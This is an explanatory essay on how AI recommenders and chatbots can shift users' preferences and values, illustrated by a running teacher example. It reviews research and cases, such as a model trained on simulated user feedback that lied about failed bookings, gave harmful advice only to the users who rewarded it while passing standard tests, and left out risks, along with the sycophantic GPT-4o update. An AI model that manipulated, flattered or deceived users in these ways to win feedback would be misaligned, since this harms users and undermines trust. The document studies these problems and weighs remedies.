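### Hidden incentives in recommender systems

Researchers first studied this problem in systems that recommend news or videos. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modeling its users better or by making its users more predictable. It can make them more predictable by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

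They built a simple test of whether a short-sighted system would pursue such an opportunity. A program plays many rounds against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round, much as the first worksheet loses a point now and brings a larger gain later. They rewarded the program only for the current round, so it should have learned not to cooperate, and with simple training it almost never cooperated.

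They then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation became common, especially in large populations. This happened even when selection was based on a single round, because a program that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is benefiting from that when selection happens. Similarly, a version that gives worksheets today has probably given them before, to a teacher who now rates them at 9.

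In the researchers' simulated news service, the same kind of selection made predictions more accurate and made users' interests drift further. The researchers had assumed that people become more interested in whatever the service shows them, so the simulation can't measure how often real readers change in this way. It does show that a different training procedure can increase the drift even if the measure of success stays the same.

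In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used simulated users to compare a short-sighted recommender with one trained on long-run engagement. The long-run system scored 7.49 for engagement and the short-sighted one 5.71. But when judged by the preferences users had started with, the long-run system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The long-run system had moved users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. The researchers had deliberately designed the simulation so that doing this would increase engagement.

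### Which of her ratings should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why it is hard to choose which of the teacher's ratings the system should serve. In the usual mathematical model of a decision-maker, a fixed reward function scores every action. In the paper's model, that function depends on the person's state of mind, which can change over time and which the AI can influence. The same action can then have several scores, and the designer has to decide which one to use.

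They compare eight ways of deciding. The table applies them to the teacher, assuming she would have kept her original ratings without the assistant.

| Ratings the assistant serves | Choice for the teacher | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Those she holds at each moment | Worksheets (23 to 18) | Rewards changing her if it pays later |
| Those she holds at the end | Worksheets (27 to 18) | Rewards changing her even in a single session |
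| Those she held at the start | Help with thinking (18 to 15) | Ignores whatever she learns later |
| Those she would have held without the assistant | Help with thinking (18 to 15) | Gives no credit for improving her judgement |
| Those she holds at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | Help with thinking | Rules out every worksheet, even a useful one |
| The next rating only | Help with thinking (6 to 5) | Can still reward influence that pays at once |
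| One set that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set, each of which must find the plan at least as good as no assistant | Depends on how well she manages alone | May leave the assistant nothing useful to do |

The last rule, which the researchers propose themselves, allows influence that all of a person's possible selves would accept. If the teacher rates sessions without the assistant at zero, using worksheets throughout passes the test, because 15 and 27 are both above zero. If she can think through a lesson alone and would rate that at 6, any worksheet fails by her original ratings, and the assistant can offer only help that is no better than having no assistant.

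An assistant that serves a person's original preferences can still change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet, and then to stay one, however miserable he was.

Making the system short-sighted doesn't always help either. Suppose a flashy worksheet earns a 7 today but fails in class, and the annoyed teacher rates the next two sessions at 3 whatever the assistant does. A plainer worksheet would lead to a 6 in all three sessions. A system that optimizes only the next rating picks the flashy worksheet, while one that optimizes the total picks the plainer one, because 18 is more than 13. Clickbait works similarly, and Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding it was one of YouTube's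 reasons for exploring longer horizons.

They argue that recommenders trained on long-run engagement roughly follow the first rule in the table. Standard training of chatbots is closer to the second, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgement. This second comparison is looser, since a paid rater who reads one answer isn't much like a teacher who has used an assistant for a term.

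The mathematics doesn't determine which influence is legitimate, because the same numbers can describe a good lesson or a manipulative one. Which preferences should count is a philosophical question. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having answered it.

A developer who has chosen a rule still needs a model that can detect when someone's preferences change. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on months of simulated conversation in which a life event had changed what the user wanted. All of them picked the user's old preference more often than random errors would explain. Such an assistant may lock people into their earlier preferences because it can't detect that those preferences have changed.

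### Language models and simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn harmful ways to please people. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from other language models playing the users.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style chats, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because the simulated users rewarded support. When a booking tool failed, the model told users their booking had gone through. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions.

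The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise those users from clues in their background and gave everyone else appropriate answers. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Paid raters are harder to target this way, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

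Most of this differs from the teacher's problem because the model exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had, so it didn't need to change the users. The closest parallel is a set of conversations in which users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned not to mention the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic but argue that a model could learn to single out the few people who would react that way.

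The experiments also included training over as many as ten steps, where changing a user should bring more reward. Harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps, apparently because the training was unstable. The experiments are therefore good evidence that models can learn to game feedback, but much weaker evidence that they learn to change someone over many sessions for the sake of later reward.

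Real people may also be harder to fool than simulated ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of models trained to win over simulated audiences, notes that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish made-up claims. But a user who gets bad advice may not find out it was bad until long after rating it.

### What companies have tried on real users

Meta has trained a model on the heart emojis that people give its assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as part of the reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

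| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% increase means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

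The trained models became more cheerful and said goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The model trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said "bye" turn after turn. This confirms that a model trained on real users' reactions can learn behavior that nobody wanted. It doesn't show that users changed, since they may have liked cheerful replies all along.

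A better-known case is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small test seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it largely for that reason.

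Here the selection step failed as well as the training. When deciding whether to release the version, OpenAI gave too much weight to users' short-term approval. Again, there is no evidence that anyone's preferences changed, and the model was available for only a few days.

Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger are the closest real case to repeated selection. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of models that Meta developed to increase engagement, each built partly on conversations with earlier ones. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in what the researchers call breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth.

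A week is long enough for Monday's chat to affect what someone wants on Friday. A version of the model could therefore win a weekly test either by being more enjoyable to talk to or by making people keener to chat with characters, and engagement figures can't distinguish the two. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators for the reward because users' reactions were too noisy. They used predictions of whether someone would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up only to choose training examples. So training probably put less direct pressure on the model to change users than in the teacher's example, but the weekly tests still selected for whatever kept people engaged.

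*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed video recommender trained directly on users' behaviour, which increased watch time by 0.6% in a live test. The report argues that such signals reduce the risk of gaming because they reflect real preferences. That makes sense if the worry is a faulty model of what users like, but not if the worry is that the system creates real preferences, as it did with the teacher's 9.

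Ordinary training may also favour answers that give the assistant more authority. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to get Claude to do things like make someone's moral judgements for them. The model sometimes scored such an answer above a better one. They suspect this happens because people like such answers in the moment.

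Memory could make this more personal, because a system that remembers the teacher can learn what influences her. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models agreed with users' mistakes more often when they used a memory system than when they reread the earlier conversation. This held across three memory systems and five models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked stored user profiles to more agreement, but not in every model. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, possibly because it was bad at building profiles. Neither paper measured whether anyone's preferences changed.

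### Remedies and what they cost

Developers could penalise a system for changing people's preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 recommender study, the penalty compared users' preferences with the ones they had started with, and with the ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The penalty largely worked, and the long-run system's score, judged by users' initial preferences, rose from −0.08 to 6.21. But engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this loss as slight, though a company that depends on engagement might consider it significant.

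The penalty also applies to changes that people would welcome, and it requires a model of how their preferences change. A model learned from past behaviour ranked the systems correctly but overrated the one trained without the penalty, giving it a combined score of 7.2 when the true score was 3.4.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a training method meant to remove the reward for changing people without penalising change itself. The designer first marks part of the world, such as people's preferences, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by steering it. The training then scores each action as if it had no effect on the delicate part.

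The system would score three worksheets at the teacher's current rating of 5 each, for a total of 15, so it would choose help with thinking instead. If a colleague then persuaded her to like worksheets more, her current rating would rise to 9 and the system would start to offer them. The system can respond to her new preference, but it would not earn a higher score by causing the change itself.

The method has several drawbacks. Designers need a way to observe preferences and a causal map of how actions, preferences and ratings affect each other. They generally can't estimate the relevant effects from experiments without further assumptions. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which is partly a moral choice. An assistant trained this way would not be rewarded for helping someone develop better preferences, which is part of good tutoring.

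Removing the incentive to change users doesn't stop the change. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method for removing it in Krueger's simulated news service. Users' preferences drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy, but they still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The teacher's ordinary drift towards worksheets would also continue even if the assistant had no incentive to cause it, because it comes from how much time the assistant saves her.

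Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to keep moving each program to a different copy of the environment, so that the later benefits of its actions went to another program. This mostly worked in their simple tests but not in the news service. For assistants, it would mean regularly giving each user a different model, which would annoy anyone who relies on a familiar one.

Safety training and filters seem less promising. When Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, the therapy model did better on safety tests but still gave harmful advice to the users who rewarded it. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead.

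Since GPT-4o's failure, OpenAI has said that it will block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good. This adds a human check to the selection step, but it relies on staff noticing the problem, and a slow change in what users want would be much harder to spot than flattery.

Others want training to account for longer-term effects. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, objects that ratings from single sessions favour answers that feel supportive at the time. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes tracking how people change over long periods and using the results as rewards or limits in training. This could catch harm that a rating on the day misses, such as a loss of skill. But a longer horizon can also increase the reward for changing people, so the choice of what to measure matters a lot. If developers asked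 the teacher after the three sessions how good the help had been, her new ratings would favour worksheets by 27 to 18, an even wider margin than in the ratings she gave along the way.

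## How do researchers measure these changes over time?

To find out whether an assistant has changed someone, researchers have to estimate what that person would have done without it. Randomized experiments give the best estimates, but most last only a few minutes to a few weeks. Chat histories can go back years, but they show only what people asked the assistant.

### Six study designs

| Design | Question it can answer |
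|---|---|
| Giving access at random | What changes when people get an assistant? |
| Removing access at random | What changes when existing users stop? |
| Eligibility threshold | What changes for people who only just qualify for access? |
| Predicted adoption | What changes for people whose earlier habits led them to adopt one? |
| Following the same people without random assignment | How does each person change? |
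| Classifying conversation logs | What do people ask for, and how often? |

Researchers can randomly choose who gets access to an assistant, which makes the groups with and without it alike on average in every other way. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used this design with students. Students with AI studied for as long as the others, but the share of that time they spent writing was about five percentage points lower. The design works best with people who don't use an assistant yet, and such people are getting harder to find.

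Removing access at random avoids that problem, as when Zhao and colleagues paid daily ChatGPT users to stop. But this mainly shows which effects reverse quickly, because people who give up an assistant can still differ from people who never had one. If the teacher is out of practice at talking with students, two weeks without the assistant won't fix that, so the experiment would miss this part of the change.

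Researchers can compare people just above an eligibility cut-off with people just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. A study of open-source maintainers who got GitHub Copilot for free used this method. The results apply only to people near the cut-off, so the study provides little evidence about someone who has just learned to code.

When people decide for themselves whether to adopt an assistant, researchers can use predicted adoption, also called the instrumental variable method. They look for something that makes people more likely to adopt an assistant and affects the outcome only through that adoption. Blank and colleagues used the websites that households visited in 2021, though they couldn't fully rule out that this browsing affected the outcome in other ways.

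Researchers can follow the same people over time, but without random assignment they learn how people change and not why. Over two years, a teacher who uses an AI assistant may also change schools or have a child, and either could explain a change in what they do or value. Researchers can cover far more people by classifying conversation logs. Anthropic's researchers, for example, had a model rate 1.5 million Claude conversations. But unless the logs link each user's conversations, a change from one year to the next might come from new users rather than from changes in existing ones.

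### Three hundred donated chat histories

European data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 ChatGPT users to request and donate their chat histories. Half were American, and the rest lived in Germany, Italy, Spain or France. Everyone had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and the average history covered almost two years. Participants had generally written these messages before joining the study, so they had little chance to adjust them for the researchers.

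The researchers used GPT-4o to label about 135,000 ChatGPT conversations from January 2023 to October 2025. The labels covered the topics, which the researchers grouped into 40 categories, and whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion in each exchange. They also recorded whether users took up the suggestions and follow-up questions at the end of ChatGPT's replies. To check the labels, the researchers labelled 50 conversations themselves. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 70% of the time for topics and 72% for roles. The researchers also disagreed with each other fairly often, since it isn't always clear when someone is treating ChatGPT as a companion.

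Participants discussed a wider range of topics with ChatGPT over time. The researchers' measure of topic diversity rose from about 1.0 in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, to 1.7 by mid-2025. If they calculated it with natural logarithms, as is usual, that is equivalent to going from about three equally common topics to five or six. The share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from around 40% to nearly 70%. Participants followed at least one of its suggestions in about 11% of conversations before GPT-4o and almost 50% by the end.

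Some of this could happen just because people chat more. Someone who has thirty conversations in a month has more chances to cover different topics, or to treat ChatGPT as a companion, than someone who has three. The average share of each person's exchanges that were companion-like is a better measure, because more chatting doesn't automatically raise it. That share rose from 5.7% to 9.1%.

Even that increase may partly reflect changes in ChatGPT. GPT-4o classified the user's role from both sides of the conversation, and a warmer reply can make the same question look more like a chat with a friend. The share of ChatGPT's messages with human touches, such as "I" or an expression of feeling, rose from about 30% to 60%, while the share of exchanges in which users addressed it like a person stayed between 20% and 30%. GPT-4o's release also brought more natural voice conversations. People treated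 ChatGPT as a companion in 35% of voice exchanges, compared with 14% of other exchanges.

The monthly averages also cover whoever was active that month, so they can change just because new users join. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam et al., 2026) dealt with this by comparing each person with themselves over time. Its 52 participants donated about 141,000 messages they had sent to ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers counted how often people with subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job, asked the assistant to judge, decide or write for them instead of helping them work it out. The odds of this rose by 40% a year, so someone who did it with 50% of such questions would do it with 58% a year later. But these requests didn't grow as a share of all messages.

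Tracking the same people over time doesn't always confirm the overall trend. Hicke and Tomlinson tracked individual Bing Copilot users and found that their range of topics shrank, although this study covered a different product and a shorter period.

These histories give good evidence that people's use of assistants changes but, like other usage logs, weaker evidence of an activity shift.

### Recording time, choices and values

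In a time diary, people write down everything they did during a day. The diary covers offline time, and its entries have to add up to 24 hours, so nobody can report doing more of everything. But diaries are tedious to fill in, and a single day may not be typical. Researchers can instead ask for an entry whenever a particular thing happens. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), ten Korean workers gave up language models for four days and could open a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. These entries show where an assistant fits into someone's day, which a normal diary could miss.

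Researchers can also use what psychologists call experience sampling, sending people several short surveys a day that ask what they are doing right now and with whom. People don't have to remember much, but it takes many answers to describe one person. If the teacher answered 70 surveys at random moments during working hours, the estimate of the share of time she spends with students would still be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. A drop from 20 hours to 15 in a 40-hour week, which is 12.5 points, would be hard to detect in her alone but easy to detect in the average for a few hundred teachers. Zhao and colleagues asked only once a day, which is less of a burden but relies more on memory.

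Browser and application records don't rely on memory, which is a big advantage because people often misjudge their own behaviour. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) found that about 60% of TikTok users were roughly right about how much time they spent on the app, and nearly all the others overestimated it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected tasks to take longer with AI than they actually did. Only 12 of Cheng and colleagues' 52 participants correctly named the role in which they used AI most.

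Records are also incomplete. The browsing data that Blank and colleagues used leave out visits shorter than three seconds and identify only the computer, not who is using it, so researchers can't separate a parent's browsing from a child's. Screen recordings show more, and *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) used them to divide programmers' time into 27 activities.

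To measure preferences, researchers can ask for ratings or offer a real choice, and the two can give different impressions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, and promised to carry out the decision of anyone who won. Participants first discussed the split with an AI or another participant, or received no advice. They rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But donations didn't differ significantly, averaging £26 after AI advice, £28 after human advice and £30 with no advice. Someone who saw only the ratings might have expected the AI to have more influence.

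Researchers could also test whether the teacher's preferences have changed by offering her a real choice between a finished worksheet and a free half-hour with a student. They could make the offer once before she gets the assistant and again a year later.

Many researchers measure values with the PVQ-RR, a 57-item questionnaire with three items for each of Schwartz's nineteen values. Each item briefly describes a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

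Some people give high ratings to nearly everything. Someone who rates achievement 5 and caring 6 may have the same priorities as someone who rates them 3 and 4. Researchers therefore centre the answers by subtracting each person's average across the whole questionnaire from each of their ratings. If these two people's averages are 5 and 3, both score 0 for achievement and +1 for caring.

Centring can lower a value's score even when a person's rating of it stays the same. Suppose the teacher comes to rate achievement and a few related values higher, which raises her overall average from 4 to 4.2. If she rates caring 5 both times, her centred score for caring falls from +1 to +0.8. Caring now counts for less relative to her other values, but she doesn't report caring any less. Researchers who want to know whether people care less about others also need to look at the original ratings.

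People who answer the same questionnaire more than once may also remember their earlier answers, so Rahman and colleagues split the PVQ-RR into three forms, each with one description per value. In a trial with 100 people, scores for the four groups of values on each form correlated 0.88 to 0.97 with scores on the full questionnaire. But average scores on the forms differed by up to 0.37 points for some groups of values, about as much as the shift the researchers later found after a chat. If everyone had filled in the forms in the same order, these differences could have been mistaken for changes in people's priorities. The researchers therefore varied the order and compared each group's change with that of the control group.

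### What can distort the results

People who volunteer for a study may be unusual. Of the 932 people who started Cheng and colleagues' survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished the study. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who donated their conversations with Character.AI were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. The researchers adjusted for these differences by modeling who donates, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about why people refuse. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that donors used ChatGPT about as often as non-donors, although the comparison included only established users.

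People usually choose whether to use AI, which biases comparisons between users and non-users. Random assignment removes this bias, but it also removes the choice, and an assistant may have different effects on people who wanted it and people who didn't. Shi and colleagues could study this difference because they asked people whether they wanted an AI or a human before assigning them to one.

Dropout can undo the benefits of random assignment. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. About 16% of people with a chatbot didn't complete all twelve sessions, with similar rates for all three chatbots. The similar rates are reassuring, but people may still have quit for different reasons. For example, people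 who dislike praise might have quit the flattering chatbot, while people who like praise quit the challenging one.

Participants may also guess what a study is about and answer accordingly. Rahman and colleagues told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing language models, and revealed their interest in values only at the end. Researchers can't hide the purpose of a study that blocks ChatGPT for two weeks. Even when researchers tell the truth, participants may not believe them. Maier and colleagues promised that there was no deception, but only 64% of the people who received human advice believed that they had talked to a human.

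People in a control group may still use AI, because they can open ChatGPT on their phones. Suppose 40% of them use an assistant anyway, compared with 90% of the group that gets one from the researchers. The two groups then differ in use by only 50 percentage points, so the measured difference in outcomes will be about half the real effect of using an assistant.

Models can change during a study too, as they did for the people who donated their ChatGPT histories. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this by using one dated version of GPT-4o and starting every chat with no memory of earlier ones. Week three is therefore comparable with week one, but the study is less like everyday use, where models get updates and increasingly remember past conversations.

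Offline time is hard to record, which is one reason Blank and colleagues couldn't tell what the extra leisure browsing replaced.

The hardest error to detect occurs when people start to use a rating scale differently. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, though both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. The flattering chatbot's users may have enjoyed their friends less, or they may have enjoyed them as much as before but raised their standard for a 6. Researchers could check by asking people to rate the same fictional friendships in every survey. If those ratings fall too, the standard has probably changed.

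Researchers also have to word a question the same way each time they ask it. Ibrahim and colleagues first asked participants about seeking advice from "an AI chatbot" in general and later about seeking it from their assigned chatbot, so the main analysis couldn't use the first answer as a baseline.

### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). They also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect (a 5% significance level). With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about:

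n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the effect size in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the power. A study needs about 115 people per group to detect an effect of 0.37, the smallest of the three value shifts that Rahman and colleagues found. It needs about 1,570 per group to detect an effect of 0.1, which is about the size of the change in loneliness during two weeks without AI.

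Measuring people beforehand reduces the number of participants a study needs, because their first answers partly predict their later ones. If the two correlate at r, the study needs only 1 − r² times as many people. With a correlation of 0.7, it needs 51% as many, or about 800 per group to detect an effect of 0.1. Repeated surveys help similarly. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 but could detect one of 0.1, partly because they surveyed participants up to five times.

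Rahman and colleagues had 50 people per group. By the simple formula, they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 or more, and would have missed a real effect of 0.37 more than half the time. Their earlier measurement lowered the detectable effect to about 0.44, but an estimate still had to reach roughly 0.31 to be statistically significant. If the real effect were 0.1, any significant estimate in the expected direction would have been at least three times the real effect.

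The shift is probably real, since people moved in the same direction after talking to each of three assistants, although all three comparisons used the same control group. It may well be smaller than reported. The study is weak evidence that the shift disappeared completely by the next task, because it could easily have missed a remaining effect of 0.1 or 0.2.

### A direct test of uneven help

Most experiments vary whether people have an assistant or how it talks to them. To test the effects of uneven help directly, researchers would have to vary which tasks the assistant does well, then follow what people do and value. No study seems to have done this, though a few come close in some respects.

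The study that recorded programmers' screens randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. But the tasks came from lists, so the experiment couldn't show whether AI would lead people to choose different work. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an AI withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions out of eight, but the experiment lasted only about 15 minutes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for longer and varied a chatbot's style, specifically how strongly it tried to build a relationship with them.

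In a better test, researchers could give every teacher an ordinary assistant and randomly assign the teachers to groups. One group would also get a tool that makes producing worksheets much faster, and a second would get a tool that makes marking much faster. Both groups would save about the same amount of time, so any difference in how they spend their weeks should come from which task became faster. A third group would get moderate help with both tasks, to show whether dividing the help evenly prevents the shift.

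In 2025, Suh and Oh asked Korean workers about 156 tasks and found that the average time saving from AI tools was only 1.9%, which is probably too little to change anyone's week noticeably.

For a year, the teachers would answer several short surveys a day during one week of each month, and the researchers would collect application records. Every three months, the teachers would choose between the same three options: a finished worksheet, a set of marked essays and half an hour with a student. They would fill in the full PVQ-RR at the start, after six months and at the end. Half of each group, again chosen at random, would then lose their extra tool while the measurements continued for a few months. If those teachers went back to their old timetables, and their choices and values had stayed the same throughout, the tool would have changed only what was convenient.

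Detecting a value shift of 0.1 would take about 800 people per group if values at the start and end correlate at 0.7. That correlation may be optimistic, because the average for a single value was 0.53 after one year in a Dutch study by Leijen and colleagues. At 0.53, each group needs about 1,130 people, or 1,410 at the start if a fifth drop out. The two main groups together would therefore need about 2,800 teachers. That is a lot for a psychology experiment, but Microsoft's Copilot trial covered more than 7,000 office workers.

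## When is such a shift harmful, and what can be done about it?

Whether a shift harms someone depends partly on which of their preferences we use to judge it, and every simple answer fails in some cases. The most workable test is probably whether the person would have accepted the change if they had understood how it was happening. But that test leaves out the teacher's students and everyone else her choices affect. Many remedies have been proposed, but there is hardly any evidence on whether they prevent lasting changes in preferences or values.

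### Judging by her preferences before or after

Suppose the teacher's preferences really have changed. She used to rank half an hour with a student above a finished worksheet. After a year of using the assistant, she ranks the worksheet higher, even when both would take her the same amount of time.

If we judge a shift in someone's values by her earlier preferences, it counts as a loss, but so do some changes that almost everyone welcomes. For example, a trainee teacher who mainly wants a quiet classroom may come to care whether her students understand photosynthesis. By her earlier ranking, she has become worse at setting priorities.

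Judged by her later preferences, the change is a gain, but so is any change that succeeds in altering what she prefers. If she had come to care only about her monthly worksheet count, she would approve of that too. Her approval at the time is no more reliable as a test. Anthropic reports that users tend to look favourably on conversations in which Claude could undermine their judgement.

The philosopher L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014) why people can't always solve this by thinking ahead. Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way, and change what they care about. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. People can't know in advance what being a parent will be like for them, and the preferences they use to decide may change once the child is born. Paul suggests that they can still choose rationally by asking whether they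 want to discover who they would become.

Rohin Shah gave a grimmer example in a discussion with Wei Dai about corrupted values. The journalist Christopher Hitchens defended waterboarding as an interrogation technique, then agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. He must already have known it was very unpleasant, but the experience taught him something that descriptions hadn't. Most people would trust his later view more than his earlier one, which is hard to explain if earlier preferences should always take priority.

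The teacher's case is less dramatic, and nobody offered her a choice about who to become, since she accepted one worksheet at a time. Paul's argument still applies, because a warning on the first day could have helped her only so much when she could only have guessed how she would feel a year later.

Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that someone whose values change should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. In the earlier example of three sessions, worksheets are worth 15 by the teacher's first ratings and 27 by her later ones, which put every worksheet at 9. Help with thinking is worth 18 by either set of ratings. If her later ratings get a weight of w and her first ratings get 1 − w, worksheets are worth 15 + 12w, which is more than 18 when w is above a quarter.

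This is a reasonable compromise, but the verdict depends entirely on the weights, and Pettigrew doesn't give one set that everyone must use. The compromise also assumes that a 9 from the later teacher means as much as a 9 from the earlier one would have. An assistant that tried to raise this average could still do so by changing what she likes. If there were no upper limit on how much she could come to like worksheets, a big enough change would outweigh her earlier preferences, whatever fixed weight they were given.

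### Judging by how the change happened

John Christman's paper *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) looks at a desire's history instead. Roughly, a desire counts as a person's own if they paid attention to its development and didn't resist it, or wouldn't have resisted it if they had paid attention. Their ability to reflect must also have been unimpaired, and their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

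To apply this test to the teacher, someone could show her how the year went. Worksheets became twice as quick to make in September, her talks with students got shorter from October, and by spring she was avoiding the difficult talks because she was out of practice. Her new preference passes if she says that the worksheets helped her students and that she would have agreed to all of it. It fails if she is dismayed to learn that she was avoiding people, even if she would still rather make a worksheet this afternoon.

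The test suits unintended shifts because the usual problem is that nobody was paying attention. It also explains why a good lesson and a sales pitch can differ even when they produce the same preference. But the teacher who looks back has already changed, and she may be too forgiving of whatever changed her. An assistant that helps her review the year could also bias the review.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a longer list of conditions for AI developers. People's values should develop coherently, in ways they endorse on reflection, and on the basis of accurate beliefs. There should also be limits on how far an AI can manipulate people, and it should leave them more able to act when they are unsure what they want. The paper divides preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity, and general values. The teacher might want a quick worksheet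 at nine in the evening while still thinking of herself as someone students can talk to. An assistant that considers only her request will miss how she sees herself.

Several of these conditions require the same judgement calls as before. Whether she endorses a shift on reflection depends on when she reflects, and requiring coherence could rule out the sort of upheaval Hitchens went through. The condition about accurate beliefs is easier to apply. If she prefers worksheets because she thinks they raise test scores, and they don't, her preference is based on a mistake by anyone's standard. The last condition also helps, because it favours keeping options open without first deciding which is best. By that condition, a shift that leaves her unable to hold a difficult conversation is worse than one she could reverse next term.

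### Can a value system be corrupt by its own standard?

One objection is that nobody's values can be corrupt, because they can only be judged by those same values. Someone who made this point to Dai in 2018 expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, so their values wouldn't rank the two at random. If an argument then persuaded them to prefer one, it would probably have changed their beliefs about the situations and not their values. And even if their values did rank the two at random, the ranking couldn't be wrong by those values.

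Dai, who had already argued that some values are less arbitrary than others, partly agreed. He suggested that our values apply to our mental picture of the world, so in a very alien situation the picture breaks down before the values do. People would still make mistakes, but about the world rather than about what they value. In Dai's earlier example, someone who gives to an ineffective charity can be wrong about how much good the donation does even if their values haven't changed.

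People may recognise a mistake only before or after making it, or when a friend points it out. For example, someone can know on Monday that they make bad decisions when drunk and still make one on Friday. Another commenter seems to overlook this in arguing that if people can never recognise that their values have gone wrong, the problem is hopeless, and if they can, their complete values were fine all along.

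The teacher doesn't need an outside standard to find fault with her new preference either. She still wants to do right by her students and, presumably, not to fool herself about whether she is. If she has the new preference because she now finds the conversations awkward, it fails by standards she still holds. The objection is much stronger when all of a person's values have changed together, because none of them conflicts with the change. Only their earlier self or other people can then find fault with it, which again raises the question of whose view counts.

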